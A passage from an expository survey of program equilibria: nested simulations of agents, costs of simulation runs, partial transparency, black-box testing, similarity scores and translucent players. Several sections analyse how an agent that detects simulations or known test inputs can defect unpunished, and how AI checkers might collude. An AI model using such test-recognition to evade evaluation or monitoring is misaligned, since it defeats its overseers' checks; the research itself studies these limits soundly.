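An agent that recognises the simulations can escape retaliation. Kovarik and colleagues consider two versions of this objection. One is that simulations indistinguishable from reality are impossible in principle, perhaps because consciousness can't be simulated and a conscious agent would know it was conscious.

They answer that an AI agent learns about its surroundings only through a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce exactly. Even if conscious, human-level AI could always tell a simulation from reality, simpler agents can't. Developers already routinely test such agents without the agents noticing. The question is therefore whether an agent can be capable enough for a given task and still simple enough for a simulation to fool.

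The second version is that a capable agent could in practice find a way to tell whether it is in a simulation, for instance by running a randomly chosen experiment. Kovarik and colleagues take this more seriously, and expect it to become sharply harder to prevent as the agent has more contact with the outside world.

In their example of an easy case, Alice and Bob each want to give to the same charity but worry that the other will contribute nothing. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that reads a list of numbers and returns an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her computer and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. If her software has no security holes, the programs receive only the list and can't detect whether they are at the top level.

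Suppose each of them values every dollar the charity receives at 60 cents. If both give $100,000, each is $20,000 better off than if neither gives. A person who gives nothing while the other gives $100,000 is $60,000 better off. The retaliation rule therefore works if p is at least 40/60, or 2/3. At p = 2/3, it takes an average of two nested runs.

If the agents had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would also need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

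An agent might also notice an occasional clue that makes the real game more likely. If the clue never appears in simulations, the agent can defect on seeing it without facing retaliation, so cooperation breaks down. Suppose instead that the clue does appear in simulations but is k times as common in the real game. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on the clue gains 1 if the agent is real and loses 2 if it is simulated, so defecting is worthwhile only if k(1 − p) is more than 2p. When p is 1/3, any clue that is more common in the real game is enough to break cooperation. When p is 0.99, the clue would have to be more than 198 times as common in the real game.

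An agent that doesn't know its own depth is like someone who may wake several times in identical circumstances without remembering earlier awakenings. Philosophers disagree about what such a person should believe, but the dispute doesn't affect the result. Only one pair of agents in the chain sees a given number of simulations below it, so by the time an agent chooses a move, it can't confuse this decision with another one in the same chain.

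Most methods of assigning beliefs then give a probability of p^n(1 − p) that the agent is n levels below the real game. This is also the chance that the equivalent repeated game lasts exactly n more rounds. Generalised single halfing gives a different answer, but its probabilities also differ from the usual ones in ordinary repeated games of random length.

### Who pays for the runs

Kovarik and colleagues leave a price per simulation to future work. If the players split the total cost equally whatever their agents do, it lowers both players' payoffs without changing the equilibria, because the number of simulations depends only on chance and no agent can reduce it by choosing a different move. By contrast, a player who submits Oesterheld's program could save money by leaving out the checks.

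The fee does limit how large p can be. The table assumes the prisoner's dilemma and a charge of 0.1 for each run.

| Continuation probability (p) | Average number of runs | How much more common a clue can be in the real game | Payoff to each player after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 1 time | 2.975 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times | 2.95 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 times | 2.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 times | 2.55 |
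| 0.99 | 99 | 198 times | −1.95 |

Setting p just above 1/3 keeps the cost of simulation lowest, but cooperation then breaks down if an agent finds even a weak clue. A higher p protects against clues but requires more runs. At p = 0.99, the players would do better to stay away and get 1 each, unless a run cost less than about 0.04.

The players might instead let their agents decide before each run whether to pay for it. If the opponent cannot tell declining from the device stopping by chance, each agent would decline, because it expects to see cooperation anyway and would save its share of the cost. No simulation would then run, so every agent would know it was real and defect.

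To prevent this, the device has to tell both agents who declined, and the agents have to treat declining as a defection. At p = 1/3, an agent that declined would then save an expected 0.025 but lose 2. Kovarik and colleagues mention that if agents had to consent to each run, they would decide without knowing how deep they were. An agent could then face the same decision several times in one chain, and the methods of assigning beliefs could give different answers.

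Both players must also trust the device's operator, as Alice and Bob trust Cecile. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptographic tools might let the players run the simulation together, so that if one quits partway, nobody learns anything. A player could still stop early to save computing time, so the other player would have to treat an interrupted run like a refusal to simulate.

### Joint simulation without a shared device

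Cooper and colleagues give each player a program that does the same thing without a common device, as long as the programs share a sequence of random numbers. Each program reads the sequence until it finds a number below ε, and the position of that number sets its depth. It then runs every player's program, including its own, at every shallower depth, giving each one the same sequence with the beginning cut off. The programs it runs can't determine how many levels lie above them.

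Because each of those programs starts more runs, the number of runs grows quickly. With two players and a depth of 10, one program would start 59,048 runs, and with three players more than a million. Most of these runs are duplicates, since there is only one distinct run for each player at each depth. If the program stores the results, it needs 20 runs for two players and 30 for three.

The shared sequence ensures that all players see a defection at the same time. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. If they all cooperate, each gets 10, but one who tries to run off with more gets 14. A single lawyer can't stop this, because the remaining pirates can't pay the fee. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. If all three hire lawyers whenever a simulation shows a defection, a defector averages 14(1 − p) + 9p, which is at most 10 when p is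 at least 0.8. Without a shared sequence, one pirate might see the defection while another doesn't. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that work by running one another then can't sustain full cooperation.

When programs do their own simulating, players again have an incentive to leave out costly runs. A shared device removes this incentive, because the players have to pay for the runs even if their programs ignore the list.

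## Seeing only part of the opponent's program

A shared device removes the temptation to skip costly runs, but runs deter defection only if they reveal it. A run may cover too few situations or show only the probabilities of the other player's moves, and an agent may recognise a simulation and behave well in it. Let d be the probability that a run catches a defecting program, and assume for now that a run never accuses a cooperating one. A player who simulates with probability q then retaliates against a defector with probability qd, so the deterrence condition applies to that product:

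qd ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, qd must be at least 1/3.

| Chance that a run catches a defector (d) | Checking rate needed (q) | Average cost per game if a run costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 41.7% | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.067 |
| 1/3 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | No rate is high enough | – |

A run that catches fewer than one defector in three cannot deter defection in this game, even if the player makes it every time. Repeating the run helps if each run misses defectors independently of the others. Two runs that each catch 20 percent of defectors together catch 36 percent, which is just above the one-third needed. But if the program defects only in cases the runs never cover, repeating them does not help.

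False accusations weaken deterrence too, because they punish cooperation. If a run accuses a cooperating program with probability f, a program that always cooperates averages 3 − 3qf, while one that always defects averages 4 − 3qd. Cooperation is at least as good when

q(d − f) ≥ 1/3.

A run that catches 90 percent of defectors but also accuses 60 percent of cooperators is therefore no use, although it misses very little.

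A player can also read a program instead of running it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models do this by giving them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84 percent of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name. The models did worse on strategies that use random draws.

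If o4-mini misjudged cooperators and defectors at the same rate, d would be 0.88 and f would be 0.12, and a player who relied on its answers would have to check 44 percent of the time. That estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody wrote these strategies to mislead a reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. Each program received the opponent's full source code, and the rules they describe neither reduced a program's payoff for running that code nor limited how much it could run. Their games therefore don't test whether a program would keep checking if each check lowered its payoff.

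### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues, who worry that AI agents will collude when they are supposed to check one another, model partial sight more generally. Both players choose from a finite list of programs that both know. Each program receives a belief, which gives a probability to every program on the list, instead of the opponent's code, and uses it to choose a move.

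A transparency map determines what belief a program receives about the opponent's program, depending on which program the opponent submits. If the belief always gives probability 1 to the submitted program, each program knows its opponent exactly, as in Tennenholtz's model. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the programs learn nothing about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the original game. Under any map, two programs that ignore their beliefs and play a pure Nash equilibrium of the original game are still in equilibrium, so mutual defection is always an equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

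A program can use a threshold rule to act on its belief about which opponent it faces. For each possible opponent, it works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. If the total is 0.7, a program with an α of 0.6 cooperates and one with an α of 0.8 defects.

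When the proof-searching program DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") has full access to its opponent's code, no opponent can exploit it. The threshold version gives up some of this protection, because it can cooperate with a defector if its belief gives enough probability to other programs. The threshold version's proofs also concern what each candidate would do if it knew exactly which program it faced, while the real opponent has only a belief about this.

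### Deviations that leave no trace

A player has undetectable deviations if they can change their program's move without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every possible move, the player must be able to submit another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

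To see why, take two programs in equilibrium, and let x be a best reply by player 1 to player 2's move. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same to player 2 but plays x on the belief it receives. Player 2's program then makes the same move as before. Since player 2's program hasn't changed, player 1's new program receives the same belief as the old one and plays x. The original programs were in equilibrium, so the switch cannot raise player 1's payoff, and player 1's original move must already have been a best reply. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two moves form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, programs that ignore their beliefs can produce any pure Nash equilibrium.

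If even one player in the prisoner's dilemma can deviate without being detected, that player defects in every pure equilibrium, and the other player then does better to defect as well.

The theorem covers only equilibria in which each player submits a single program with certainty. If player 2 chose at random among several programs, player 1's program might receive any of several beliefs, and the definition guarantees that it makes the right move for only one of them.

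Black-box testing is a practical example, in which a tester cannot read a program but can see what it does on a set of test inputs. The owner can change what the program does on any other input without the tester noticing. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing therefore deters defection only if the program cannot distinguish the inputs of the real game from test inputs.

For example, suppose the real game puts the program in one of 1,000 equally likely situations, and the tester always tests the same 900, and the program's owner knows which ones. A program that defects in the other 100 passes every test, however often the tests are repeated, and averages 3.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

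Suppose instead that the tester picks one of the 1,000 situations at random after the owner has submitted the program, and defects if the program defects there. A program that defects in a share s of the situations gains s on average. The tester catches it with probability s, which lowers its payoff by 3, so it averages 3 − 2s. A single test is therefore enough to deter defection if the owner can't predict it, even though 900 tests known in advance are not. If the tester runs the test only with probability q, the program averages 3 + s(1 − 3q), and the required checking rate is again 1/3.

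### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also computed how much programs must see of each other to cooperate. They used a list of eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, each 1 less than Oesterheld's. The last column of the table shows how many programs on the list, including itself, each program cooperates with when it has full access.

| Program | Rule | Cooperates with |
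|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 8 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result | 5 |
| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite | 6 |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1 |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent | 5 |
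| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate | 3 |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect | 5 |

With full access, the game with these eight programs has three kinds of equilibrium. Both players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. In the third, both players cooperate 11 times in 18, and their average payoff is 1.5. In the fully cooperative equilibria, each player can submit CooperateBot up to two-thirds of the time, as long as the rest of their submissions are programs that retaliate. The minimum share of retaliating programs, 1/3, equals the deterrence threshold for these payoffs.

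They used replicator dynamics to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, members of a large population each use one of the programs and meet at random, and a program's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. All 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mixture, ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of them. When they added two more programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot, 97.5 percent of the populations reached full cooperation.

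To model partial sight, they gave all eight programs the threshold rule and built beliefs that give the most probability to the submitted program and less to programs that differ more from it. They used two families of maps from submitted programs to beliefs. In one, the difference between two programs is the number of opponents against which they act differently. In the other, it is based on the structure of their code. The transparency level t, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that one random draw from the belief would remove. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

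They varied t in steps of 0.01 and repeated the calculation at several levels of caution. The table shows the lowest t at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Maps based on behaviour | Maps based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population at or above these levels reached full cooperation. Below them none did, and almost all ended in mutual defection. With the behavioural maps, populations in three narrow ranges of t cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated about 20 percent of the time. A caution of 1 requires full transparency because, at any lower level, the belief gives every program on the list some probability, so a program with that caution always defects if it would defect against even one of them.

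The two columns show that whether cooperation is possible depends on what the bits describe as well as how many there are. Less cautious programs need fewer bits about the opponent's code than about its behaviour, and the reverse is true of more cautious programs.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the threshold rule. A program receives the whole belief, not one random draw from it, and at any t above 0 the submitted program has the highest probability. A program that picked the most probable opponent would therefore always identify it correctly, even if the probabilities differed only slightly. The experiment measures how much transparency programs need when they use this rule, not how much information cooperation requires.

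The experiment is also limited because a player who deviates can only switch to one of the eight listed programs, so nobody can write a new one that resembles DupocBot but defects in places the map doesn't cover. Two of the outcomes between programs also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues assume one answer, and they report that under the other, full cooperation still appears at high transparency but without a single threshold. Running an opponent or searching for a proof doesn't reduce a player's payoff in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether players would keep programs that check if checking did.

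### A single similarity score

Players can also cooperate if all they learn about each other is one number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy whose only input is a number measuring how different the two policies are. In the main example, a policy is a threshold θ, and it cooperates if the measured difference is at most θ. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

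Suppose both players submit a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the error is never more than 1, so both always cooperate. A player can defect more only by lowering their threshold, which widens the gap and makes the other policy defect more as well. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this is what happens if one player lowers it:

| Lowered threshold | How often that player defects | How often the other defects | Payoff to the player who lowered it |
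|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

For small changes, the other player's defection rises half as fast as the deviator's. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and the other's defection reduces it by 3, so any response rate above one-third deters defection. The score is enough without any code because the threshold is the whole policy. A player can't change what the policy does without changing the score, so this example has no undetectable deviations.

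The result depends on the kind of error. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 2 instead of 3 and the errors follow a bell curve, both players choose the same threshold, which is no higher than the most likely error, so they cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any outcome that gives each player more than their floor is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, which amounts to Tennenholtz's comparison of texts. A constant measure, like a constant transparency map, supports only the equilibria of the original game.

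Under more natural measures, similarity also leads to fairer agreements than full access to code does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in symmetric games like this prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets three conditions. One condition is that no policy counts as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. If the payoffs were unequal, the player earning less could gain by copying the other's policy.

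The researchers also trained pairs of neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gives a payoff of −1 and full defection −5. When the networks only took turns learning to do well against each other, they ended up defecting in practically all 26 runs. In 28 other runs, each network first learned to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks, and then the pair trained against each other. The pairs cooperated almost fully after the first stage but less after the second. In the end, 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77.

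*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. An agent that considers changing its strategy treats the change as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. The equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria when similarity is 0, while at a similarity of 1 (exact copies) the agents must choose the best outcome they can reach by all acting alike. No submitted code enforces a response, so cooperation depends on what each agent believes about the other.

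### Decisions that may leak

Beliefs about the other player's response can also deter defection when nobody is running a check. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two large firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and a plan to sue may leak to the other firm, which would then sue too. If a firm believes that this will happen with probability ε, it does better not to sue when

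pε > r.

In the usual notation, r is T − R and p is T − P, so ε must exceed the same threshold that qd has to reach. The leak replaces the check and costs the other firm nothing. Halpern and Pass joke that two countries might therefore both gain from spying on each other.

*Translucent Players* (2016) uses such detection probabilities to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability β, but to switch to defecting with probability α if the player plans to defect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3β on average and defecting earns 1 + 3β(1 − α), so cooperation is better when αβ is more than 1/3. For a player who is 60 percent sure the other will cooperate, cooperation is better if the detection probability is above about 56 percent.

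This deterrence requires much less than a program game, because neither player has to submit code or commit to a response. It also guarantees less, because Halpern and Pass's main result rules out a move only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other move. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can earn 3 and defection can earn as little as 1, so rational players may cooperate, but they may also defect. The model takes each firm's belief about leaks as given. If the firms are wrong about how often plans leak, nothing in the model protects a firm that trusted the other.

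### Buying a noisy signal

In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) study games in which one player can buy noisy information about what the other has decided to do, and they work out which payoffs can result. Their 1998 working paper of the same name covers the chain-store game, in which an established shop decides whether to fight a new competitor or accommodate it. If spying is cheap enough, some shops fight and others accommodate, because spying would reveal nothing new if all of them did the same.

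In games where each player chooses between two moves, Solan and Yariv find that whether an equilibrium with spying exists depends on how payoffs differ between the ordinary equilibrium and the case where one player visibly moves first. Kovařík and colleagues compare the same two situations to define generalised trust games.

Suppose Alice's $7,000 test is noisy, so that it catches a defecting program with probability d but always clears a cooperating one. As before, her checking rate is 5/6 divided by d. She is willing to mix when the average loss that a test prevents, which is 100d times the defection rate, equals the fee of 7. The defection rate is therefore 7/(100d).

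| Chance that a test catches a defecting program | How often Alice tests | How often the program defects | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.3% | 7.0% | 16.25 |
| 95% | 87.7% | 7.4% | 15.79 |
| 90% | 92.6% | 7.8% | 15.28 |
| 85% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 14.71 |
| 80% | Never | At least 40% | 0 |

A slightly less accurate test hurts Alice only a little, as long as testing every time would still deter Bobble. At 80 percent accuracy, testing every time would no longer deter Bobble, so Alice can't do business with Bobble based on one test.

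Alice can recover part of the loss if she can test again after a clean result and the second test misses independently of the first. In equilibrium, she always tests once, and after a clean result she tests again about 21 percent of the time, which is just enough to make Bobble indifferent. But Bobble must defect about 32 percent of the time for the second test to be worth its fee, and Alice earns only 3.4. If both tests miss the same hidden defections, the second one is worthless and she walks out.
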